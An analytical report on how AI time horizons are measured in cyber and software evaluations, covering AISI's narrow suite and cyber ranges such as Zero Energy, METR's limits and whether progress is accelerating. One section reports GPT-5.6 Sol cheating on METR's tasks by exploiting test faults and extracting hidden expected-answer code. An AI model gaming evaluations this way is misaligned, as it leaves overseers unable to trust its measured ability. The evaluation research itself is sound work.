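A model with a 50% horizon below about 16 hours would have less than a 5% chance of solving all six tasks, so 16 hours is a reasonable lower limit. Six successes set no upper limit, and they barely distinguish between the horizons in the last three rows, which range from about a month of work to more than a year.

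Running each of the six tasks ten times would add little to the evidence from the first six attempts, because repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way. If all 60 attempts were independent, 60 successes would raise the lower limit to about 310 hours.

A few failures on longer tasks help far more. Suppose the model also tries six 40-hour tasks and solves three. The best-fitting 50% horizon is now about 80 hours, and the results would be about 30 times less likely if the horizon were 1,000 hours. Without the 40-hour tasks, a 1,000-hour horizon fit better than an 80-hour one.

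In a real suite, even a very strong model fails some shorter tasks, and the program uses these failures to estimate how the curve continues. The estimated horizon depends heavily on the curve's steepness, *β*. If a model solves 95% of ten-hour tasks, a *β* of 1 gives a 50% horizon of 77 hours, a *β* of 0.6 gives 300 hours and a *β* of 0.4 gives over 1,600 hours. If the model's success rate doesn't fall with task length, *β* is zero and the model has no horizon.

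### AISI's six longest tasks

The longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite come close to this example. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI lifted the token limit.

Both models therefore have very wide intervals on AISI's chart, whose scale runs from six minutes to four days, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The upper ends of the intervals reflect the assumed shape of the curve beyond 12 hours, where AISI has no tasks, so they are not evidence that either model can do work that takes an expert several days.

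The lower ends are better supported, but they also depend on six tasks. AISI's bootstrap redraws tasks from the existing suite, so every redraw of Mythos Preview's longest tasks contains only successes, and the results don't reflect the possibility that the model would fail a seventh. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could move its estimates in either direction.

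The ceiling also hides differences between strong models. A model much more capable than Mythos Preview could do no better on the six tasks, so its measured horizon would show little of its advantage. If the measured trend flattened after such a model came out, the test's ceiling could be the cause.

### METR's 16-hour limit

METR ran into the same problem with software tasks, although its suite has five times as many long ones. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1. That suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours.

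The limit is well below 30 hours because evaluators need to see the curve fall on both sides of the horizon. With a *β* of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would still solve 37% of 30-hour tasks, so evaluators would not see the part of its curve below 37%.

The same difficulty arises in a very different test, in which models do tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of 37 sets of tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. These high scores made the S-shaped curve less suitable for describing GPT-6 Astra's results.

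### When the scoring of cheating decides the result

A long horizon can also become undefined because evaluators can't agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

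METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. This figure could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success could make the figure too high, because finding the answer in a badly protected file takes much less skill than the task was meant to test.

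Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most for the estimate. The suite had so few informative long tasks that losing several brought back the ceiling problem. The upper end of the resulting interval is nearly six years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

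The choice of rule mattered less for the earlier GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose longest estimate is at least 24 times its shortest. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article by Smith that is labelled as AI-generated, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts.

Valid solutions are harder to tell from invalid ones in hacking tasks, because finding a way in that the designer overlooked is part of the skill. A model that gets a flag by an unplanned route may have shown the ability the task was meant to measure, or may have found a fault that exists only in the test. Evaluators have to read the record of the attempt to decide, since a program that checks only the flag would count both as successes.

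### Longer tasks and what they cost

The most direct way to measure longer time horizons is to add longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that models had nearly saturated the new suite as well.

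The new tasks also changed METR's estimates of older models' horizons. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

To keep a series comparable, evaluators have to run the old models on the new tasks, which isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. For its trend since 2019, it had to combine new results with old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

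Timing people is the main expense. METR measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. It describes both building tasks and timing experts as "super expensive". Timing an expert on a week-long task means hiring a specialist for that week, and someone who gives up on the fourth day must still be paid for four days.

The next table shows how quickly the expense grows with task length, assuming 30 tasks of each length, two experts timed on each task and no failed attempts. The last two columns show the time a 12-hour horizon would take to reach each length, first at AISI's February rate of 4.7 months per doubling and then at 2.6 months, the middle of AISI's mid-2026 range.

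| Task length | Expert hours | Full-time years | Time gained at 4.7 months | Time gained at 2.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 720 | 0.4 | None | None |
| 40 hours (a week) | 2,400 | 1.2 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 167 hours (a month) | 10,020 | 5 | 18 months | 10 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 120,000 | 60 | 35 months | 19 months |

Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the expert hours needed to time them, but adds only a fixed amount of time before models can solve them. A government institute or a well-funded non-profit could afford to time week-long tasks. Year-long tasks would require 60 years of paid expert work. Even if every expert started on the same day, the timing would take 12 months, and at the faster rate models would reach tasks of that length in 19 months.

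Estimating task lengths takes much less work than timing people, and moderate errors in the estimates need not change a horizon much. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10–15% when METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't explain them. But errors that affect only the long tasks can still distort the trend.

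A cheaper substitute is to infer human times from AI models' results, as Liu and colleagues do. But this method needs tasks that some models solve and others don't. If every model fails a task or every model solves it, the results give only a lower or upper bound on its difficulty, respectively. The method therefore works worst for the harder tasks needed to measure longer time horizons.

METR's tasks are self-contained, and none have a model talk to a person over several exchanges. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon should mean working alone for three years or working with a manager's usual feedback.

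Despite these obstacles, METR extended its software measurements in November 2026. The update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is 2.5 times METR's old limit. In METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

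### Cheaper ways to keep failures in the data

A tighter token limit produces failures without new tasks or expert hours. Evaluators can also easily apply it to older models by reusing the existing records. But failures caused by the limit, like GPT-5.5's failure on one of AISI's six longest tasks, reveal little about a model's skill. Evaluators would also have to keep lowering the limit as models need fewer tokens.

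Evaluators can initially require a higher success rate without running new tests, by recalculating every model's horizon from the same results. With a *β* of 0.6, moving from 50% to 80% divides the horizon by five, which delays reaching the suite's ceiling by about 11 months if horizons double every 4.7 months. Moving from 80% to 90% adds another six months. But AISI already uses 80%, and its suite has reached its ceiling.

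Measuring a horizon at a higher success threshold takes more tasks, because failures are rarer. A model that solves 90% of long tasks would fail fewer than one of AISI's six long tasks on average. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. METR also notes that getting better at very hard tasks can flatten the curve of a model's success rate against task length, which lowers its 80% horizon.

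Evaluators can also give credit for partial progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) does this on 46 long command-line tasks, each with a 90-minute limit. In 79% of unsuccessful runs, the model was still working when time ran out. Pass-or-fail scoring would give all of these runs zero, however much of the task the model had completed.

Partial credit makes very long tasks useful before any model can complete them, but it can't distinguish between models that already solve every task. It also requires checks for each stage of a task, and evaluators would have to rescore or rerun older models. They could not add the resulting horizons to an existing series, because the horizons would have a different meaning. On METR's tasks, for example, partial scores nearly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

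Of these remedies, only longer tasks can show the limit of a model's ability without changing the success rate or the token limit. A practical compromise would be to add a few week-long tasks, time experts on as many as possible, and rerun the older models that are still available. But the harder tests AISI announced in May are mainly cyber ranges, which are scored by the number of steps a model completes and do not give a time horizon.

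## Simulated networks: evidence beyond the horizon

Since April 2026, AISI's most striking results have come from its simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite no longer distinguish between the strongest models, but the ranges still can. They can't yet be used to calculate a time horizon, so inferring the pace of progress from them requires care.

### What a range tests that a short task does not

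A CTF task gives the model a machine that is certain to have a weakness, with a flag hidden behind it. In a range, the model has to find the machines, choose which to attack, keep track of what it found many hours earlier, and recover when a promising route fails. A model could be good at each separate skill and still fail because it loses track of the plan.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes other shortcomings of public CTF tasks, which it calls unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. AISI adapted such tasks for its early tests, then began to build its own networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software.

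The two ranges that AISI used until May 2026 did not meet all of these aims. AISI describes both as small, undefended company networks, and the model starts with a foothold inside.

Two ranges are too few to estimate a time horizon. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. If a model completes it in three of ten runs, a standard 95% interval for the model's true success rate on this range is 7% to 65%. With a steepness *β* of 0.6, the model's 50% horizon could then be anywhere from one hour to 41 hours. More runs would narrow that interval, but the calculation also assumes that The Last Ones is exactly as hard as the average 20-hour task, and testing that would require more ranges.

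### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

To complete The Last Ones, a model must reach protected data in a company's internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* scores a run by how many of the nine milestones it reaches, so an unfinished run still shows how far the model got. Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, simulates an industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

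| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, no complete run |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs complete |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs complete |

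Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either range. AISI said its April tests showed continued improvement on CTF tasks and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones. gentic.news gives two complete runs out of ten for GPT-5.5, while AISI's May post gives three. AISI may have repeated or rescored some runs between the two reports.

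Differences of this size are hard to interpret with only ten runs per model. The two versions of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in nine of their 20 combined runs. If they were equally good at it, chance would split those nine at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version improved, because it was the first model to complete that test.

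Models may have improved more gradually than the move from partial to complete runs suggests. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting past each of the 32 steps, counting retries, and a run ends at the first step the model can't get past.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
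| 99% | 27.2 | 73% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% adds eight steps to the average but nearly triples the share of complete runs. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a single very hard one could stop every model until one gets past it, which would make the rise in complete runs even more abrupt. A first completion is therefore weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability. The average number of steps completed is a better guide to how quickly models approached that point.

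Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with a "weak security posture". The model's success did not show whether models could get through a better-protected network, so AISI began building a series of harder ranges to find out.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* reported results from the hardest of the new ranges. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its three parts, for corporate work, network management and research, are administered separately. According to Help Net Security, its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security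 software on the machines.

The larger change from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route to the goal. The designer of an ordinary CTF task or range puts in a weakness and knows that a solution exists, but AISI did not know whether Zero Energy had one. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that this review found no complete route to the goal.

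The models received the objective and no hints. They had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and prove it by submitting one secret value from an administrator's account. This makes the result easy to check, but a failed run gives no score comparable to the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

Some press reports confuse the two ranges. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* calls Zero Energy a "weakly defended" network, but AISI uses that description for The Last Ones.

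### The results on Zero Energy

AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that it is reliable on this particular network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher than that. The same calculation gives 76% for GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs.

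| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median run time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour to run, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

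Only run time and cost still separate the two models here. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models reached its ceiling the first time AISI used it.

None of these hours measure how long a human would take. Help Net Security's detailed account of AISI's technical report doesn't estimate how long an expert would need for Zero Energy, and such an estimate would be hard to make. An expert can estimate the time for The Last Ones by adding up the steps in its planted route. For a network with no known route, someone would have to guess how long the search would take, or pay experts to attempt it and accept that they might find nothing.

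AISI was impressed by the models' methods as well as their success rate. The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges. The difference may be partly due to the design of the ranges, since a planted route gives a model less reason to do original research.

### A forecast that failed

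AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them during the year.

AISI tests these models professionally, so its failed forecast is evidence of unusually fast progress. The evidence is indirect because the forecast depended on judgements of both how fast models improve and how hard the range is. AISI could have judged the models' progress correctly but overestimated the range's difficulty.

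The network was easier than AISI had planned because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that they therefore began from "assumed compromise", the term security testers use when they give an attacker a place inside the network. According to Diario TI, AISI's review had missed the error.

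AISI's forecast applied to the range as designed, without the fault. Nobody knows whether the Astra models would also have got through the outer machines, or how many more hours and tokens that would have taken. AISI plans to correct the fault, strengthen the separation between parts of the network and test models from two starting points, one outside and one inside. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much difference the fault made.

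### A floor or an easy pass?

Several other conditions made Zero Energy easier. It had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was narrow, and unlike most companies' networks, the network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

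AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse such work. The results therefore measure the models' underlying ability, as a capability test should, but anyone who asked the public versions to do the same work would get a different result.

The lack of internet access and human help also held the models back. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results. It therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times.

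The results establish a "floor" for what the models can do on this network from this starting point, because the models had to do the work themselves. They don't establish a floor for networks with active defenders or with no accidental opening, because AISI tested neither. The misconfiguration matters less for comparing the three models, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access. It presumably did, which would mean it failed despite the error.

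### Irregular's comparison of the same two models

Irregular, the company that worked with AISI on token budgets, has also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison used many separate tasks, so the results depend less on the quirks of one network. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome, though a developer has little obvious reason to want its model to look more dangerous.

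FrontierCyber, the largest of Irregular's three test suites, has 226 challenges on current, commercially available software and hardware. Like Zero Energy, it has no planted weaknesses or set routes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
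| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, but apart from the elite group, these ratings predicted the models' performance poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. AISI's experience with Zero Energy was similar. Even specialists find it hard to predict how difficult a task will be when it has no known solution.

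Models can still improve a lot on FrontierCyber, unlike on AISI's narrow suite and Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. But the model did find and exploit several previously unknown weaknesses that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used products. Irregular has reported these weaknesses to the companies and groups responsible for the products.

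Irregular's CyScenarioBench is closer to a set of ranges. Each of its ten scenarios is a long, multi-stage operation in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

The same two models scored 0% and 100% on Zero Energy. Performance on CyScenarioBench also improved a lot, but from about a quarter of attempts succeeding to about three fifths. CyScenarioBench's average over ten scenarios gives a better idea of the size of the improvement than a single network whose difficulty happens to fall between the two models' abilities.

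Scores near the maximum can hide differences between models. On Irregular's shorter tasks involving simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, so the models look almost equal on these tasks alone. The gap was wider on tasks about finding and exploiting weaknesses, where they scored 100% and 85%. GPT-6 Astra barely improved on tasks about avoiding detection, scoring 52% compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy could not have shown this lack of progress, because nobody was watching for intruders.

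Dividing the rise in log-odds by *β* gives a very rough estimate of how many times the horizon doubled. Irregular's percentages imply a rise of 1.24 on FrontierCyber and 1.36 on CyScenarioBench. If *β* is 0.6, each rise would be slightly more than two doublings. With a *β* of 0.9 it would be about one and a half, and with 0.3 more than four. Irregular doesn't report how long the tasks take humans, so nobody can check which value of *β* is right.

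Diario TI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a July model, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Two doublings in about two months would be much faster than any published cyber trend. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have been behind the frontier when it was released, since METR's standard scoring placed it below the older Mythos Preview. If so, comparing the two models overstates how fast the frontier advanced.

### What passes and failures can say about pace

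The same problem affects AISI's reading of Zero Energy. AISI presents the result as a sign of rapid advance since April, when Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones. But all three models in the Zero Energy results come from OpenAI, so there is no result for Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show whether Mythos Preview would also have failed. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models in future.

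Mythos Preview would probably have done much worse than the Astra models on Zero Energy. Even its newer version failed four of ten runs on The Last Ones, which has weaker defences and a planted route, and seven of ten on Cooling Tower, so it would be surprising if it solved Zero Energy every time. But it might have solved some runs. In that case, the advance since April would be in reliability, on a kind of task that models could already sometimes complete.

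A single range also exaggerates differences between models. Because repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way, a modest gain in ability can raise a model's success rate on that task from near zero to near 100%. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows that the difficulty of Zero Energy lies between the two models' abilities, but not how far apart those abilities are.

The dates at which models first solved the two ranges don't give a rate either, because the difference in length between the ranges is unknown. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview's April result. If The Last Ones is a 20-hour task and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, models should have been able to complete a 42-hour task five months later. With a doubling time of 2.6 months, the middle of AISI's mid-2026 estimate, that figure would be 76 hours.

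The September model's solution of Zero Energy would fit the older trend if experts needed about 40 hours from the models' actual starting point, but it would imply faster progress than even the newer estimate if they needed several hundred. No human time is available, so the result is compatible with both. The comparison favors the slower trend in one respect, because Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in only some of its runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it finished.

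The ranges do show substantial gains within a few months, and these gains don't depend on anyone's estimate of human time. In April, the best result was occasional success on a small network with weak defences and a planted route. By December, AISI had seen two models succeed every time on a better-protected network with no planted route. Irregular's separate tasks also show improvement, so a fault in Zero Energy can't account for all of it.

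Testing Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would be the cheapest way to learn more about the pace. Ten runs would cost about $4,300 if each cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's median run. Ideally, AISI would also run both Mythos Preview and the Astra models on the corrected version, and pay a few experts to attempt the same network.

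## Is the pace accelerating? The argument premise by premise

The strong results since April 2026 could reflect a lasting acceleration or a single jump. The shorter doubling times could also be corrections to earlier estimates, if progress was faster all along than evaluators had thought.

A faster doubling rate and a one-time jump lead to different forecasts. A two-hour horizon that doubles every eight months takes almost three years to reach a 40-hour week. At 4.7 months per doubling it takes 20 months, and at 2.6 months it takes 11. A one-time jump of two doublings would save 16 months at the eight-month rate, but each later doubling would still take eight months.

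The case for a lasting acceleration rests on four premises:

1. AISI's doubling times of eight months and 4.7 months measure the same thing at different times.
2. The faster recent trend does not come from a convenient start date.
3. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 lie above the trend by more than measurement error.
4. They lie above it because growth has become faster, and not because of a single jump.

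### Do eight months and 4.7 months measure the same thing?

AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, a change it calls "already an acceleration". But the two estimates cover overlapping periods, so they do not compare an earlier period with a later one. The November trend runs from early 2023 to late 2025, and the February trend runs from late 2024 to early 2026. About 11 of the 14 months in the February trend are also in the November trend.

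From February 2023 to November 2025, a horizon that doubled every eight months would have doubled 4.1 times. If it was already doubling every 4.7 months from December 2024, 2.3 of those doublings fell in the last 11 months, leaving 1.8 for the first 22 months, or about one a year. By this rough calculation, the doubling time would have fallen from about 12 months to 4.7 in late 2024, more than a year before AISI's estimate reflected the change.

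Alternatively, the doubling time may have stayed at eight months until November 2025 and then shortened. The horizon would then have had to double about 1.6 times between November and February, or once every eight weeks, to bring the average doubling time since December 2024 down to 4.7 months. That is possible, but several models would have had to contribute to the rise, because AISI's estimate stays at or below 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

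Much of the fall in the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 is therefore probably due to a revised estimate. The fall still points to a real acceleration, but one that began in late 2024. Both calculations use simple averages and assume that the tests stayed the same. AISI did not state a token limit for the November figure, so a change in test conditions could also have contributed.

Peters had already found a doubling time of about five months in mid-2025, but this is weak evidence that AISI's eight-month estimate was too long. His figure depended heavily on GPT-2's very uncertain horizon, and the later Lyptus study found a speed-up since 2024, like AISI's, instead of a constant five-month pace.

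AISI could settle much of this by refitting the trend to only the part of its November data from late 2024 onwards. A doubling time near five months would mean that the pace was already faster when AISI published the slower figure, while one near eight months would mean that the faster estimate came from adding the models of the following three months.

### Is late 2024 a fair place to start?

An analyst who can choose where a trend starts can often find a faster trend, especially when the data include few models. Starting with a weak model makes the trend line steeper, just as ending with a strong one does.

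AISI chose to start its trend line with the reasoning models for a reason that did not depend on its cyber results. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024. Starting there also avoids counting any one-time lift from written reasoning as growth, because the line's first point already includes it. Lyptus' trend since 2024 begins before o1-preview, so it could count such a lift as growth.

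The best evidence for a break around that time comes from outside cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of progress. Epoch fitted each curve to the older models, scored it on how well it predicted results from the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process.

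Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The drop from about 12 months to 4.7 in the calculation above is a 2.6-fold change, within that range.

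Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

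The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program can also check the answer to a capture-the-flag task, and models use tools to solve these tasks. Hacking is therefore likely to show the same speed-up, although Epoch did not test it.

#### When did the break happen?

Estimates of when progress sped up differ. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a 90% acceleration of its index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's horizon in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fit to METR's data in which the faster trend begins in February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview. The post points out that several models without built-in written reasoning lie on the faster trend.

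Epoch's own scores partly support this objection. Since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason in writing. But the best score among those models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Error may explain some of the flat first year, because GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide. Still, the second year suggests that models had begun to improve faster even without written reasoning.

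Epoch AI itself warns against treating written reasoning as the only cause. Over the same few months, developers also let models use more computation when answering and relied more on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

This dispute bears more on the cause of the acceleration than on its size. If the break came in spring 2024, AISI's window lies entirely within the faster period, and 4.7 months is still a fair estimate of the faster pace. If the change was gradual, 4.7 months would instead be an average over a period in which the pace was still changing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that real accelerations might be continuous, though its detection method looks for one breakpoint.

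#### Could the scale itself create a break?

A bend in a trend can also come from the scale used to measure it. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has a good vertical axis. It compares Epoch's index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the distance between scores. Time horizons have a similar problem, as the flat region in METR's data showed.

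The agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizon is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, because they rank largely the same models and could both stretch the same part of the scale. The early data are also poor. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which estimates that the pace rose from about eight points a year to 15, advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

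Even so, the late-2024 start is fairly well supported. AISI had an independent reason for choosing it, tests on unseen data favour a break at about that time, and Lyptus found faster recent growth using different tasks. There is weaker evidence that a single change in how developers train models caused the acceleration.

### How far above the trend were Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview about six months later, in early April 2026. In six months, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 27 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or to 39 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Yet Mythos Preview reliably solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 reliably solved five.

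This comparison illustrates how surprising the new results were, but it does not measure growth. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours in six months would take 4.9 doublings, or one every five to six weeks. However, the 16 minutes is Sonnet 4.5's horizon, while the eight hours is the length of some solved tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 may also have solved tasks much longer than its horizon. Sonnet 4.5 was also not necessarily the best model of its time at hacking, so the trend may have been above 16 minutes when it came out.

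If Mythos Preview had been on the trend, its 80% horizon would have been 39 minutes. With a *β* of 0.6, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, and a model with that horizon would solve about 31% of eight-hour tasks. Even if each task took only eight hours, the chance of solving all six would have been about one in 1,000.

That chance would reach 5% only if the model's 80% horizon were about 2.7 hours, four times what the faster trend predicts. METR's 95% intervals for a single model often run from half the estimate to twice it, so an error of that size would not explain a fourfold difference.

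The main weakness is that both models' results come from the same six tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, both models benefited. GPT-5.5's success makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview's result was a fluke, but it does not show that the tasks were typical.

#### Evidence that does not depend on the six tasks

AISI also reports the share of its expert-level tasks that models solve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a 2026 paper on the governance of offensive AI, uses the scores of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5 to argue that limiting access to one model gains little time. The personal blog monkfrom.earth also gives margins of error and scores for two more models.

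| Model | Expert-level tasks solved | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | ±8.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | ±8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | ±9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | ±10.0 |

The two leading models are too close to rank. GPT-5.5 is 19 points ahead of GPT-5.4, and the margins for those two models combine to about 13 points. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap if the margins are 95% intervals, but the evidence for a real difference is much weaker if they are standard errors, which are about half as wide.

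The rise from 52.4% to 71.4% adds 0.82 to the log-odds. With a *β* of 0.6, that equals about 1.4 doublings. The two releases are seven weeks apart, and the 4.7-month trend would produce about a third of a doubling in that time. The rise therefore exceeds the trend by roughly one doubling, or somewhat less if GPT-5.4 was below the trend.

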